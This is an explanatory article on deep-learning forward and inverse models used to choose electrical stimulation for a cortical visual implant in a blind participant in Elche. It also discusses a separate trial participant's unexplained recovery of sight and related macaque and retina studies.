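A later participant in the same trial began to see with his own eyes. Alfaro and colleagues describe a 65-year-old man who had lost his sight when the blood supply to both optic nerves failed, first in one eye at the end of 2018 and then in the other six weeks later. He received his array three years and ten months afterwards, so the operation was around late 2022. The man in the *Neuron* study is a different participant, who was 27, had a brain injury and received his implant in 2024.

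Two days after the operation, while the researchers were testing thresholds on a few electrodes, the man said he could see lights and movement in front of him. They first suspected spontaneous phosphenes and tried to reassure him. He insisted, so one researcher moved their own arms into different positions, and he described the position correctly each time.

Before surgery he had scored no better than chance on a test of light, location and motion, but within a month he had the highest possible scores. The researchers ran these tests with the array switched off. He could eventually read large letters and words, and he moved around with more confidence, but his vision stayed within the World Health Organization's range for blindness.

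Alfaro and colleagues report that his visual acuity, the fineness of detail he could make out, was 23 times better six months after the operation than before it. This figure can't be a ratio of two measured scores, because they didn't give him the acuity test before surgery, when he couldn't see the screen. The evidence that his vision changed doesn't depend on this figure, and some of it is physical. Electrodes on his scalp picked up almost no response to a flickering checkerboard before surgery and a clearer one afterwards, mainly when he used his left eye.

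The cause of the recovery is much less clear. Many people regain some sight after this kind of damage, but usually within the first two or three months and very rarely after three years. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have encouraged nerve cells to grow new connections or reactivated old ones. They also point to the man's motivation and to visual exercises, for which the team tried to set aside at least half an hour a day.

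The timing makes some of these explanations less likely. Two days is probably too short for much new growth, but unmasked connections could act faster. The exercises can't explain an improvement that came before them, though they may explain some of the later gains. The implantation could also have caused the improvement, because it came only two days before the first stimulation. His acuity declined in the months after the array was removed, but by then both the stimulation and the daily sessions had stopped, so the decline doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

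He also had more potential to recover sight than it first appeared, because some fibres in his optic nerve had probably survived. Before surgery, his left pupil still reacted very slightly to light, and the scalp recordings for that eye were above the background noise. The other three people in the trial at that point had no pupil reflexes, and none of them regained sight.

The man in the *Neuron* study was probably one of those three. Rocca and colleagues had described three volunteers by 2023, so someone who received an implant in 2024 would be the fourth. Zhou and colleagues also count four participants in their 2026 review. If so, the man's reports of light are unlikely to have come from his own eyes. Alfaro and colleagues do not identify the other participants, so this is an inference from the dates.

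One recovery among four people is little evidence of how often it would happen. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 80%. The case also shows that comparing one person before and after an implant can be misleading when surgery, stimulation, training and attention from researchers happen together. Someone who judged the prosthesis by how well this man got around would have credited it with vision that came through his eyes.

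The main result of the *Neuron* study is less vulnerable to this problem, because the researchers compared different ways of choosing the stimulation in the same man. A gradual change in his brain would affect all the methods alike if the researchers tested them close together in time. The comparison can't show whether the same method would work best in someone else. The first two people the Elche group described in detail had the same kind of array in nearly the same place, and only one of them began to see again.

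## The neural network that predicts the cortex's response

Before the researchers could choose good stimulation for the man in Elche, they had to predict what any given choice would do to his cortex. They trained a deep neural network to make this prediction. UC Santa Barbara calls the network a forward model, a general term for a model that runs from cause to effect. In symbols,

r = f(s, b),

where s is the stimulation pattern, b is the resting activity recorded immediately before the stimulation, and r is the evoked activity that the network f predicts. According to DeepTech, s specifies which electrodes are active and how much current each delivers, so one could write it as a list of 96 currents, with a zero for every inactive electrode.

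The Santa Barbara group had previously used a different kind of forward model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Chalk and Fauvel (2023) worked in simulation with a model that predicted what a person would see directly from the stimulation. Training such a model on a real person would require a description of a phosphene for every example. A model of neural activity needs only the recordings, but it does not predict what the person sees.

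### How such a network learns

A neural network is a calculation built from layers of simple units, and a deep network has several layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would reduce to

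r = As + Bb + c,

where A and B are fixed tables of numbers and c is a constant. In this linear model, stimulating two electrodes together always has the sum of their separate effects, and a current has the same effect whatever the cortex was doing beforehand. The merged phosphenes and the inconsistent responses of earlier participants suggest that both assumptions are wrong.

Training starts from arbitrary weights, so the first predictions are poor. A common measure of how poor is the mean squared error,

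L = (1/N) Σ ‖eᵢ − f(sᵢ, bᵢ)‖²,

where eᵢ is the evoked activity that the array actually recorded on trial i, and N is the number of trials. The computer works out how L would change if each weight were slightly larger, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

A large network can memorise its training trials, so a low error on them doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Researchers therefore test it on trials they held back from training. They often report R², where a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

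How hard the test is depends on which trials are held back. If researchers pick them at random, most will come from the same hour as a training trial, so the test won't measure how well the network predicts responses after the brain has changed. In *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025) trained on the early part of each session and tested on the end. Their average R² fell from 0.533 on the training trials to 0.462 on the test trials. In *OMiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025) held out each whole session in turn. This is closer to how a prosthesis would be used, since it has to work on days that were not in the training data.

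### The size of the network and of its dataset

DeepTech reports that the network in the *Neuron* study had about 1.2 million parameters, mostly weights. DeepTech and UC Santa Barbara do not describe its layers, the error measure, or which trials the researchers held back. They also don't report its accuracy or compare it with a linear model. The stimulation patterns chosen with the network worked better in the man than those chosen in other ways, which is indirect evidence that its predictions were useful. But a model can rank patterns well enough to select better ones and still get the size of the responses wrong.

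The dataset was small for a network of this size, with only one stimulation for about every 190 parameters. Even if each of the 6,302 stimulations yielded a separate measurement at all 96 electrodes, there would be about 605,000 measurements, half the number of parameters. Many different sets of weights could then fit the training data almost perfectly, and some would predict new trials badly. Large networks often predict well anyway, partly because researchers penalise large weights or stop training early, but each network's predictions have to be checked on trials held back from training.

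When data are limited, a smaller network can predict better than a bigger one. Bryan and colleagues used recordings from two macaques whose neurons had been genetically modified so that light pulses could stimulate them. Their fairly simple model reached an average test R² of 0.462, compared with 0.320 for a more complex recurrent network and 0.179 for a linear model. They suggest that the recurrent network was hard to train and had too little data for its size.

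The simple macaque model needed about 6,000 trials per session to get close to its best accuracy, even though the stimulation settings never changed within a session. The Elche experiments produced about as many trials in 26 days, but with varying settings. The comparison is rough because the macaque model predicted how activity at each electrode would develop over 164 milliseconds.

A narrower prediction needs less data. In *MiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues stimulated a monkey's prefrontal cortex through a 96-electrode Utah array, and could fit in only 300 to 500 stimulations per session. After five sessions, their network could predict responses to pairs of electrodes they had never tested. They kept the current fixed, and the network predicted two numbers that summarised the activity rather than the activity at every electrode. They also chose a type of network that can exploit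 the fact that neighbouring electrodes tend to have similar effects.

### Random stimulation as training data

Random patterns separate the effects of different electrodes, and they also separate the effect of the current from that of the brain's state. If the researchers had always used stronger currents late in the day, when the man was tired, the network could have learned to link a change caused by tiredness to the current. Random selection spreads strong and weak currents across both alert and tired moments.

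Minai and colleagues found that their random patterns mostly evoked common responses and very few unusual ones. So, after three random sessions, they ran two in which the partly trained network picked 80 patterns likely to evoke unusual responses, and they added 20 random ones.

Randomly chosen electrodes also rarely form the compact groups that might make a line. On a typical 96-electrode Utah array, a 10 × 10 grid without its corners, only 172 of the 4,560 possible pairs (about 4%) are side by side. The 484 structured stimulations in the *Neuron* study may have helped to supply more of these groups.

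### What the resting activity adds

Resting activity can improve a prediction even if it doesn't change the current's effect, because brain activity a moment from now depends on activity now, with or without stimulation. Bryan and colleagues separately tested whether the same current has a different effect in a different state. They isolated the effect of stimulation by taking the difference between each stimulated trial and unstimulated recordings that had started from the same value. At 97.4% of the recording sites, this effect depended significantly on the starting value.

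When they gave their model the same resting activity on every trial, its average test R² dropped from 0.462 to 0.006. The settings were fixed within each session, so this left the model with no input that varied between trials, and it could only predict the average response. In the *Neuron* study the stimulation pattern also varied, so removing the resting activity would presumably have reduced accuracy less.

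The closest parallel to the *Neuron* model is OMiSO, a later system from Minai and colleagues. Its model also uses a stimulation pattern and the activity just before it to predict the response to electrical stimulation through an array in the cortex. Including the earlier activity improved its predictions. The review *Brain Modeling for Control* (2022) likewise concludes that models that ignore the brain's state fail to capture the variety of its responses. UC Santa Barbara does not report how much the resting activity improved the predictions for the man in Elche.

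### Modelling the neurons themselves

A deep network starts with almost no knowledge of neurons and has to learn everything from examples. The alternative is to begin with the physics. Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, did this for ganglion cells in pieces of macaque retina kept alive outside the body. They used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron fires. The model divides the cell into short segments, and in each segment the voltage V across the membrane follows, in simplified form,

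C dV/dt = I(stimulation) − I(ions) + I(neighbours).

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three currents come from the electrodes, from sodium and potassium ions crossing the membrane, and from the adjoining segments. If V rises far enough, sodium channels open, more current flows in, and the cell fires.

The researchers had to find each cell's shape, position and ion-channel density. They inferred these from the voltages the cell's own firing produced across a 512-electrode array, and from the current it took to make the cell fire using each electrode alone. This took a few minutes of recording. They then used the fitted model to predict how the cell would respond when up to three electrodes were active at once.

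The biophysical model's predictions were right for 90.6% of the combinations, averaged over 37 cells, each tested with at least 8,000 combinations. A simple rule, that a cell fires whenever any one electrode exceeds its threshold, was right for 85.8%. The gain is larger among combinations that made a cell fire, of which the rule missed 30% and the model missed 13.5%. The 90.6% comes from the best of several choices of which measurements to fit, and fitting all of them gave 89.5%.

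Lotlikar and colleagues also trained a small neural network on responses to multi-electrode stimulation from 27 of the cells. Its predictions were right 85.9% of the time for cells left out of training, hardly better than the simple rule. The biophysical model was more accurate even though it used no multi-electrode examples, which suggests that knowledge of how neurons work can replace a lot of data. The researchers note that a more elaborate network with more data might narrow the gap.

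It would be hard to repeat this with the implant in Elche. The electrodes on the retina were 30 micrometres apart, so many of them recorded the same cell's firing, which revealed where its fibre ran. The electrodes on a Utah array are 400 micrometres apart, and usually at most one detects a given neuron. The retinal model also treats each cell separately, whereas neurons in the visual cortex excite and inhibit one another. Lotlikar and colleagues list connected networks of neurons as future work. A deep network is therefore a reasonable choice for the cortex, even though it needs far more stimulation data.

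### Starting from earlier sessions

Another way to collect less data is to pretrain a model on old recordings and then adjust it with a few new ones. Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, tried this with the same 40 macaque sessions. They trained on 20 sessions, tested on the other 20, and repeated this with 20 different random splits.

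Their method, called meta-learning, rehearses the adjustment during training:

1. The computer takes trials from old sessions and sets some aside, usually 300, as if they were all the data available from a new session.
2. It adjusts a small, session-specific part of the model to fit them.
3. It measures the error on the remaining trials.
4. It changes the shared part of the model so that the next adjustment will work better.

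Each session also has its own conversion from its usable electrodes to a common set of signals, because the number of usable electrodes ranged from 42 to 94.

With 1,000 trials from the new session, the pretrained models had an average R² of 0.397, compared with 0.167 for models trained on that session alone. Pretraining also reduced the number of sessions with nearly useless predictions (R² below 0.05) from 16 of 40 to 1, although the models without pretraining did better in 8 of the 40 sessions. Those models needed 5,000 trials to reach an average R² of 0.398, and at that point pretraining no longer made a significant difference.

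Needing 4,000 fewer trials would save much more time with a visual implant than it did with the macaques. They received a pair of light pulses every fifth of a second, a rate at which 5,000 trials take 17 minutes. In one test, the Elche group stimulated its first participant once every four seconds. At that rate, 5,000 trials would take five and a half hours, and 1,000 would take a little over an hour. It is uncertain whether the same reduction in trials would be possible with an implant. Bryan and colleagues point out that, because electrical stimulation produces artefacts, it is unclear how to train one model on data from both light and electrical stimulation.

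### Where the predictions fail

A forward model describes the cortex as it was when the researchers collected the data. If an electrode shifts or the tissue around it changes, the same s and b can produce a different response. The resting activity may show some of these changes, such as a neuron that has fallen silent, but an electrode can also lose its effect on nearby cells without any obvious sign in the recording beforehand.

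Researchers can correct for drift by continuing to learn. In MiSO, each new trial updates the prediction for the pattern just used:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (recorded response − old prediction).

The factor α starts at 1 and shrinks as trials accumulate, but never below 0.1, so the prediction can always adjust to a change. Each correction applies to only one pattern, so with 4,560 patterns and a few hundred trials a day, most predictions stay out of date. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not say whether the researchers in Elche retrained their network over the months.

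Stimulation unlike the training data is a different problem, because an ordinary network produces a prediction for any input without indicating when that prediction is unreliable. Lotlikar and colleagues tested only one pulse shape and at most three electrodes, so their 90.6% may not hold for a dozen electrodes. Unfamiliar brain states could cause the same problem. The macaques were awake and watching cartoons throughout, and Bryan and colleagues have not tested whether a model calibrated during one kind of behaviour works during another. Someone wearing a prosthesis would want to use it while walking down a street as well as while sitting in a laboratory.

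The network would also fail if the researchers used it unchanged in another person. Its weights capture how each electrode affects nearby neurons, and the same electrode in someone else's cortex would sit among different neurons. Pretraining on recordings from other people might still help a new user. When Bryan and colleagues pretrained on one macaque and recalibrated on the other, the results were about as good as with pretraining on the same animal (R² of 0.407 against 0.405 for one macaque, and 0.354 against 0.373 for the other). That is encouraging, but it comes from two animals with electrodes over the same areas of cortex. The Elche trial has places for only five people, so there would be few human recordings to pretrain on.

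## How the model is used to choose stimulation

The forward model predicts how the cortex will respond to a stimulation pattern that someone has already chosen. A prosthesis has to work in the other direction, from the activity the researchers want to the currents that will produce it. This is an inverse problem. If r* is the target activity, the task is to find the stimulation pattern s that minimises

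‖f(s, b) − r*‖²,

with every current between zero and a safe maximum. The expression is the same kind of squared error as in training, but it compares the prediction with the target instead of a recorded response.

### A worked example

An invented example with two stimulating electrodes and two recording sites shows the calculation. Suppose the response is linear:

r = As + b, with A = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.1, 0.4]].

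Each microampere on electrode 1 adds 0.5 units of activity at site 1 and 0.1 at site 2. Each microampere on electrode 2 adds 0.2 units at site 1 and 0.4 at site 2. The target is 18 units at site 1 and 15 at site 2.

If the resting activity is (2, 1), the stimulation has to supply the missing (16, 14):

0.5s₁ + 0.2s₂ = 16

0.1s₁ + 0.4s₂ = 14

The solution is 20 microamperes on electrode 1 and 30 on electrode 2. If the resting activity is (6, 3), the stimulation has to add only (12, 12), and the currents fall to about 13.3 and 26.7. Without this adjustment for resting activity, currents of 20 and 30 would produce (22, 17), which is too much at both sites.

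Here the resting activity only adds to the response, but in a real cortex it can also change the effect of a current. *Personalized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* (2025), a review of stimulation through the scalp, notes that the usual methods for solving the inverse problem treat the brain as a passive electrical medium, and recommends including the brain's state in the calculation.

### Targets with several solutions or none

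The example can be extended with a third electrode that has an effect of 0.4 per microampere at both sites. When the resting activity is (2, 1), currents of 20, 30 and 0 microamperes still reach the target, but so do currents of about 6.7, 3.3 and 30, which total 40 microamperes instead of 50.

Real arrays probably offer similar choices, because neighbouring electrodes affect many of the same neurons. Researchers can make the computer prefer the cheaper patterns by minimising

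‖f(s, b) − r*‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉₆),

where λ sets how much accuracy they would give up to save current. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not say whether the researchers in Elche used such a penalty.

Other targets have no solution. With only the first two electrodes and the same resting activity, a target of (18, 3) would need 33.3 microamperes on electrode 1 and −3.3 on electrode 2. The size of a current can't be negative, so the best choice is about 31.5 microamperes on electrode 1 alone. This produces (17.8, 4.2), with site 2 above its target because electrode 1 always affects it too. A cap on the current makes more targets unreachable.

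*Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* (Barzon, De and colleagues, 2026) mapped which activity patterns stimulation could produce in the prefrontal cortex of macaques. This set, which the paper calls the reachable manifold, overlapped substantially with the patterns that the neurons produced naturally. However, stimulation could not produce some natural patterns, and it could produce others that did not normally occur.

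The choice of targets in the *Neuron* study therefore matters. If the researchers took their targets from responses they had already recorded, they knew the array could produce them, at least when the brain was in a similar state. A target designed from scratch, such as the activity that might correspond to a letter, would be a harder test. The university statements and DeepTech do not say where the targets came from.

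### Searching for a pattern with the forward model

DeepTech describes two methods that the researchers used to solve the inverse problem. One is gradient optimisation, in which the computer starts with some stimulation pattern, uses the forward model to predict the resulting activity, and keeps adjusting the currents until the prediction is as close to the target as it can get.

The calculation is almost the same as in training. During training, the computer changes the weights to reduce the error. During the search, the weights stay fixed and the computer changes the currents:

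new s = s − η × (gradient of the error with respect to s),

where the gradient shows how the error changes with each current, and η sets the size of the step. If a current falls below zero or exceeds the limit, the computer can reset it to the nearest allowed value.

In the two-electrode example, with η = 1 and resting activity of (2, 1), the first step from zero current gives 18.8 and 17.6 microamperes and a predicted response of (14.9, 9.9). The second step gives 22.9 microamperes on both electrodes and a predicted response of (18.0, 12.4). Further steps approach the exact answer, 20 and 30 microamperes.

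A search with a deep network can stop at a pattern that is better than all similar patterns but not the best overall. Researchers often reduce this risk by repeating the search from different starting patterns. According to DeepTech, the search in the *Neuron* study took about 10 to 20 seconds per target.

### A network that outputs the pattern directly

The other method is to train a second neural network, the inverse network, which takes the target activity and outputs a stimulation pattern. DeepTech reports that this network took about 50 microseconds per pattern, 200,000 to 400,000 times faster than the search. It was slightly less accurate than the search. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the search works on each target individually, whereas the inverse network uses the same weights for every target.

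An inverse network predicts the currents from the response. Training one by simply swapping the inputs and outputs of the recorded trials works badly when several patterns of current produce the same response. Suppose that 60 microamperes on either of two electrodes alone produces the target response, but 30 on each produces nothing. If the data contain both solutions, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will tend to output their average, which is 30 on each.

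Researchers can avoid this by connecting the inverse network to a forward model whose weights no longer change:

1. The inverse network receives a target and proposes a stimulation pattern.
2. The forward model predicts the response to that pattern.
3. The computer compares the prediction with the target.
4. It adjusts the weights of the inverse network to reduce the difference.

The network can then settle on any pattern that works, because the computer never compares its currents with a "correct" set. Relic, Tuan and colleagues compared the two ways of training in *Deep Learning-Based Perceptual Stimulus Encoder for Bionic Vision* (2022). They tried to reproduce handwritten digits for three simulated users of the Argus II retinal implant. Training through the forward model gave errors 15%, 24% and 32% lower than direct training for the three users. According to Relic and colleagues, direct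 training did worse because several stimuli can produce the same percept. DeepTech does not report how the researchers in Elche trained their inverse network.

The search and an inverse network trained on the forward model may both choose patterns that the model wrongly predicts will work. A network trained on a phosphene simulator can fail in the same way. Granley and colleagues warn of this problem in encoders, their name for networks that turn a target into stimulation. The only reliable check is to deliver the chosen patterns and record what happens, as the researchers did in Elche.

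### Why speed matters

A typical video camera delivers 30 images a second. If a prosthesis took 10 to 20 seconds to compute the stimulation for one image, 300 to 600 more images would arrive in the meantime. The user would see the scene as it was before they turned their head or a car moved.

At 50 microseconds, the calculation would take less than 0.2% of the time between camera images. Even on a portable processor a hundred times slower, it would take 5 milliseconds. The stimulation would take longer than the calculation. The pulse trains that the Elche group used in its first participant lasted a sixth of a second, the time the camera takes to capture five images.

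Speed also matters for adjusting to the state of the brain. The resting activity is useful because the researchers record it immediately before the stimulation, but if the search then takes 10 seconds, the brain may be in a different state by the time the current arrives. Researchers could prepare patterns for several typical resting states in advance, then use the one whose resting state is closest to the recorded activity. The published descriptions do not cover how the team dealt with the delay. DeepTech mentions only the wanted activity as an input to the inverse network, so it is unclear whether the network also received the resting activity.

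A camera-driven prosthesis would also have to convert each image into a target pattern of activity, which neither method does. Designers would need to know which activity produces which percept to build this step.

### How the patterns performed in the participant

According to UC Santa Barbara, the model's patterns brought the man's recorded brain activity closer to the targets than conventional approaches did, and needed less current. DeepTech reports the same result and describes the study as the first to show, in an awake person with a visual cortex implant, that a deep-learning model can optimise stimulation according to the brain's state.

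UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech give no figures for either improvement and do not say whether "less current" refers to each electrode or to the whole array. DeepTech also does not say whether the inverse network's slightly lower accuracy was measured in the man's cortex or only in the forward model's predictions.

The improvement is hard to judge without knowing what the conventional approaches were. A method that sets each current separately and ignores the interactions between electrodes would be fairly easy to beat. A more demanding comparison would be to search the 6,302 recorded trials for the response closest to the target and reuse its currents, because this requires no neural network. Beating that method would show that the model could find useful stimulation patterns that the researchers had not tried.

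The combination of higher accuracy and lower current is still informative. A method could save current by stimulating too weakly, but the response would then fall short of most targets. It is more likely that the conventional patterns used some of their current to produce activity that the target did not include, or used electrodes where others would have had the same effect with less current.

### From simulated retinas to a human cortex

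Beyeler's group in Santa Barbara developed this approach over several years, mainly with simulated retinal implants. In that work, the target was the image the user should see. Relic and colleagues began with a model of what Argus II users see, but it was not differentiable, so the computer could not calculate how a small change in current would change the image. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the model, using 50,000 simulated examples with 1 to 30 active electrodes. Then they fixed this network's weights and trained the encoder through it.

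The encoder made some digits recognisable with only a few electrodes by using the streaks that these implants tend to produce. Thick digits needed many electrodes and turned into large, indistinct blobs. The digits with the lowest error did not always look best, because the error is calculated pixel by pixel, which is not how people compare images.

Relic and colleagues credit a 2020 study by Jaap de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues with a similar design, which judged the encoder by whether another neural network could reconstruct the original image from the phosphenes. They point out that this network might learn to reconstruct images from phosphenes that would mean nothing to a person.

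Each of the three encoders from Relic and colleagues worked for only one simulated user. A later model from the same laboratory covered a small range of users without retraining, but it still assumed that the researchers knew exactly how each user's phosphenes behaved. In 2023 Granley and colleagues removed this assumption by giving the encoder two inputs, the target image and 13 numbers that describe the user. Their simulated implant had 225 electrodes with three settings each, or 675 numbers per stimulus. A patient could feasibly help to tune 13 numbers that apply to all images, but not 675 numbers for every image. Schoinas and colleagues later tried this procedure, called human-in-the-loop optimisation, with sighted students.

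Granley and colleagues had tested the procedure on simulated patients, who tended to choose the image with the smaller calculated error. The students agreed with the simulated patient in about half of the choices, no better than chance. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the procedure, which picks comparisons whose outcome is uncertain. The final error was also higher with the students, at 0.27 compared with 0.07 in the simulations. But 14 of the 17 students preferred the tuned images even when the simulated users had characteristics outside the encoder's training range, though the margin was smaller than in the main test.

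In the *Neuron* study, the Elche team still inverted a forward model, but the target was neural activity instead of an image, because the implant could measure neural activity after every stimulation. The team also trained the model on data from the man's own cortex instead of using a general model of many users. Granley and colleagues had used an encoder with 45 million parameters, which was practical partly because a simulator could generate as many training examples as they wanted, whereas the Elche team had only the trials it could record in 26 days.

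### Other ways to control neural activity

In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) avoided interactions between electrodes instead of modelling them. They worked with macaque and rat retinas kept alive outside the body on an array of 512 electrodes. They stimulated the tissue through each electrode alone at 40 levels of current and recorded how often each cell fired. This gave a dictionary of up to 20,480 simple stimuli with known effects.

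To reproduce an image, Shah and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks the stimulus that will most reduce the expected error and adds its effect to the total. It skips cells that have just fired, because they need time to recover. Stimuli can be a tenth of a millisecond apart. The researchers assume that the brain combines everything it receives over tens of milliseconds, so a rapid sequence would look like a single image.

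The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead. It came within 10% of a theoretical limit on what any algorithm could achieve with the same dictionary. The gap to perfect control, in which the researchers could make any set of cells fire, was more than 40%. Better electrodes or carefully tested combinations of them would therefore have helped much more than a better algorithm.

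The researchers also compared their method with the usual approach of treating electrodes as pixels. The usual approach was significantly less accurate, even though they gave it an advantage by tuning every electrode with recorded responses, which existing implants can't provide.

Their method might not transfer easily to the visual cortex, where electrodes can affect each other even when stimulated one after another. Stimuli a tenth of a millisecond apart would probably interact, so their effects might not add up as the algorithm requires.

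Barzon and colleagues found that a linear model was enough to control activity in the cortex. Their system, REACH-Ctrl, delivers random sequences of pulses through several electrodes for a short period and learns how each whole sequence changes the activity at the end of that period. It then calculates low-current sequences that move the activity to a target. Control was accurate and worked across sessions. The response to stimulating several electrodes was close to the sum of their separate effects, and earlier pulses had only a modest influence.

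Barzon and colleagues used weak stimulation and limit their conclusion to it, so it may not conflict with the evidence that electrodes interact strongly. Currents strong enough to produce phosphenes may activate overlapping groups of neurons, so that the combined effect is no longer the sum of the separate effects. If a linear model did work at those currents, a computer could solve the inverse problem quickly, without a long search or a second network. Comparing linear and deep models in the same person would show whether the deep model's extra complexity is worthwhile.

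*MindSight* (Zou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts an image into cortical stimulation. A network first filters out the background. The researchers train the whole system through a biophysical model of how stimulation changes the state of the cortex, rewarding it both for simulated neural activity from which a decoder can recover the intended content and for simulated phosphenes that look right. In tests with macaques, the system outperformed other methods on visual perception tasks. It addresses the step from image to target activity that the *Neuron* study's two methods leave out. However, its training relies on a simulated cortex, which carries the same risk as any imperfect forward model.

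Researchers can also aim for a change in behaviour instead of a pattern of activity. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a model in which artificial neurons are laid out on a sheet, like those in the visual cortex. The researchers used it to choose the images and the stimulation sites, and tested its predictions in living primates.

### In what sense the loop is closed

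UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the study, *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, describes most visual implants as open-loop because they send predetermined patterns. It says the researchers closed the loop by adapting the stimulation to the man's cortical responses. The Elche group had already used the term "closed-loop" for the system it tested in two blind volunteers in 2025. According to a university caption, *Researchers established a 'closed-loop' artificial vision system that achieves a bidirectional dialogue*, that system read neural responses and adapted to them in real time. In another caption, *These findings represent an encouraging step toward developing a visual neuroprosthesis*, Fernández says the recordings could predict whether a stimulation would produce a percept, how bright it would be and how many separate percepts the person would see. The system could then tune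 its settings automatically.

Engineers usually use "closed loop" more narrowly, for a device that measures the result of its action, compares it with the target and corrects the next action, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The worked example shows how this differs from adjusting to the resting activity. Suppose the tissue around electrode 1 changes, so that each microampere adds only 0.4 units at site 1 instead of 0.5. With resting activity of (2, 1), the old model still gives currents of 20 and 30 microamperes, but the response is now (16, 15) instead of (18, 15).

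A system that only reads the resting activity will repeat the error whenever that resting state returns. A system that corrects itself during stimulation would detect the shortfall and raise the current before the pulse train ended. A system that updates its model would learn the new value of 0.4 and use about 25.7 and 28.6 microamperes from then on to reach the target.

In the *Neuron* study, the researchers clearly adjusted the stimulation to the resting activity. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not describe any correction during a pulse train, which would be difficult because the stimulation artefact covers the neural signals at that time. They also do not report that the model was updated after each response. The researchers trained the model on the man's recorded responses, so the stimulation depended on how his cortex had responded, which a fixed recipe would not allow. But on these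 descriptions, the feedback came mainly from the training data and the measurement before each stimulation.

The distinction is less sharp when stimulations follow each other quickly. The activity just before one pulse train then includes the after-effects of the previous one, so a device that reads this activity is also responding to the results of its own stimulation. Control engineers would accept this as feedback, but it would not correct a wrong model, because the device would still use the model's old values to choose the next currents.

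OMiSO, the system from Minai and colleagues, combines both kinds of adjustment. It reads the activity before stimulation and updates its inverse model with newly recorded responses. It reached its targets more accurately than methods without these features. Shah and colleagues use "closed-loop" more loosely. In their closed-loop test on a rat retina, they calibrated the cells, computed a stimulation sequence during the experiment and recorded the response. The algorithm chose each stimulus using the predicted rather than measured effects of the earlier ones.

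Work on the stricter kind of loop continues. The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026), the programme of an October conference in Elche, lists a project on closed-loop stimulation for visual prostheses. It also lists a project on a hardware safety limit for stimulation controlled by machine learning. Such a limit would keep the currents within a safe range even if the model chose them wrongly.

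## How recorded brain activity predicts what the participant saw

The researchers compared the man's reports with both the recordings and the stimulation settings, because bringing neural activity close to a target is useful only if that activity is related to what the person sees. According to UC Santa Barbara, the evoked activity predicted the shape, size, brightness and colour of his phosphenes better than the stimulation settings did. It was also more informative about whether he saw one.

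UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech don't report how accurate the predictions were, so the size of the advantage is unknown. UC Santa Barbara's list of features leaves out position, which matters a great deal for building an image. The recordings probably add less information about position, because an electrode's place in V1's map of the visual field already gives a rough estimate.

### How to compare two predictors

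The usual way to make such a comparison is to train two decoders, programs that estimate what a person perceived from a set of measurements. One decoder receives the stimulation pattern s and the other receives the evoked activity e:

estimate from settings = g(s), estimate from recordings = h(e).

Researchers train both on the same trials, then score them on trials they held back. The score can be the percentage of correct answers for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the man saw a phosphene, or the correlation between the estimates and his ratings for brightness.

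Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers stimulate one electrode 100 times at its threshold and the person sees a phosphene 50 times. The settings never change, so the first decoder gives the same answer every time and is right on 50 trials. Suppose the evoked activity exceeds a certain level on 45 of the 50 trials with a phosphene and 10 of the 50 without. A decoder that uses this level is right on 45 + 40 = 85 trials.

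The advantage of recordings is much smaller for currents far from threshold. The Elche group's first participant did 1,500 detection trials with either no current or one above threshold. Guessing "phosphene" whenever there was a current would have been right 95% of the time, so recordings could hardly have improved the predictions. A study with many currents near threshold will therefore show a larger advantage.

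It is plausible that the recordings would predict the percept better than the stimulation settings, because the evoked activity comes between the current and the percept. That activity reflects the brain's resting state, interactions between electrodes and any drift since the last session, all of which the settings leave out. But the recordings are noisy and cover few neurons, while researchers know the settings exactly. If the percept had depended mostly on neurons out of the array's reach, the settings could have been the better predictor.

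The stimulation settings also predict some features better than others. Van der Grinten and colleagues note that a phosphene's size and brightness depend on the current, the pulse width, the pulse frequency and the length of the pulse train. They don't mention colour, so it may not be very hard to predict colour better from brain activity than from the settings.

Part of the advantage of using recorded activity may be that its relationship to what the participant saw is easier to learn. Brightness might just increase with the amount of neural activity, whereas a decoder that uses the stimulation settings has to learn what each of the 96 electrodes does and how their effects combine. With more trials, that decoder might predict as well.

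The only comparison UC Santa Barbara describes gave the first decoder just the settings. A more demanding comparison would also give it the resting activity. The forward model uses these two inputs to predict the evoked activity. If they predicted the percept as accurately as the evoked activity did, a device could estimate what the person would see before delivering any current.

### Accurate activity, consistent percepts and useful vision

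The study provides direct evidence that the model improved control of neural activity, because the researchers delivered the chosen patterns and recorded the responses. There is much less evidence that what the man saw became more consistent when the researchers repeatedly aimed for the same percept. DeepTech reports that his perception became more stable, but gives no figures and doesn't describe a test. UC Santa Barbara says only that adjusting to the brain's state could be a step towards prostheses that remain reliable from day to day.

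A direct test would repeat the stimulation over several days, sometimes with fixed currents and sometimes with currents adjusted to the resting activity. The man would describe each phosphene without knowing which kind of current he had received, and the researchers would compare how much his descriptions varied with each kind.

Better control of neural activity should make percepts more consistent, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the evoked activity has a correlation of 0.6 with reported brightness. It then accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in brightness. Even if the model could produce identical activity every time, and this activity fully caused its share of the variation, 64% of the variance would remain. The standard deviation would fall by only 20%, because √0.64 = 0.8.

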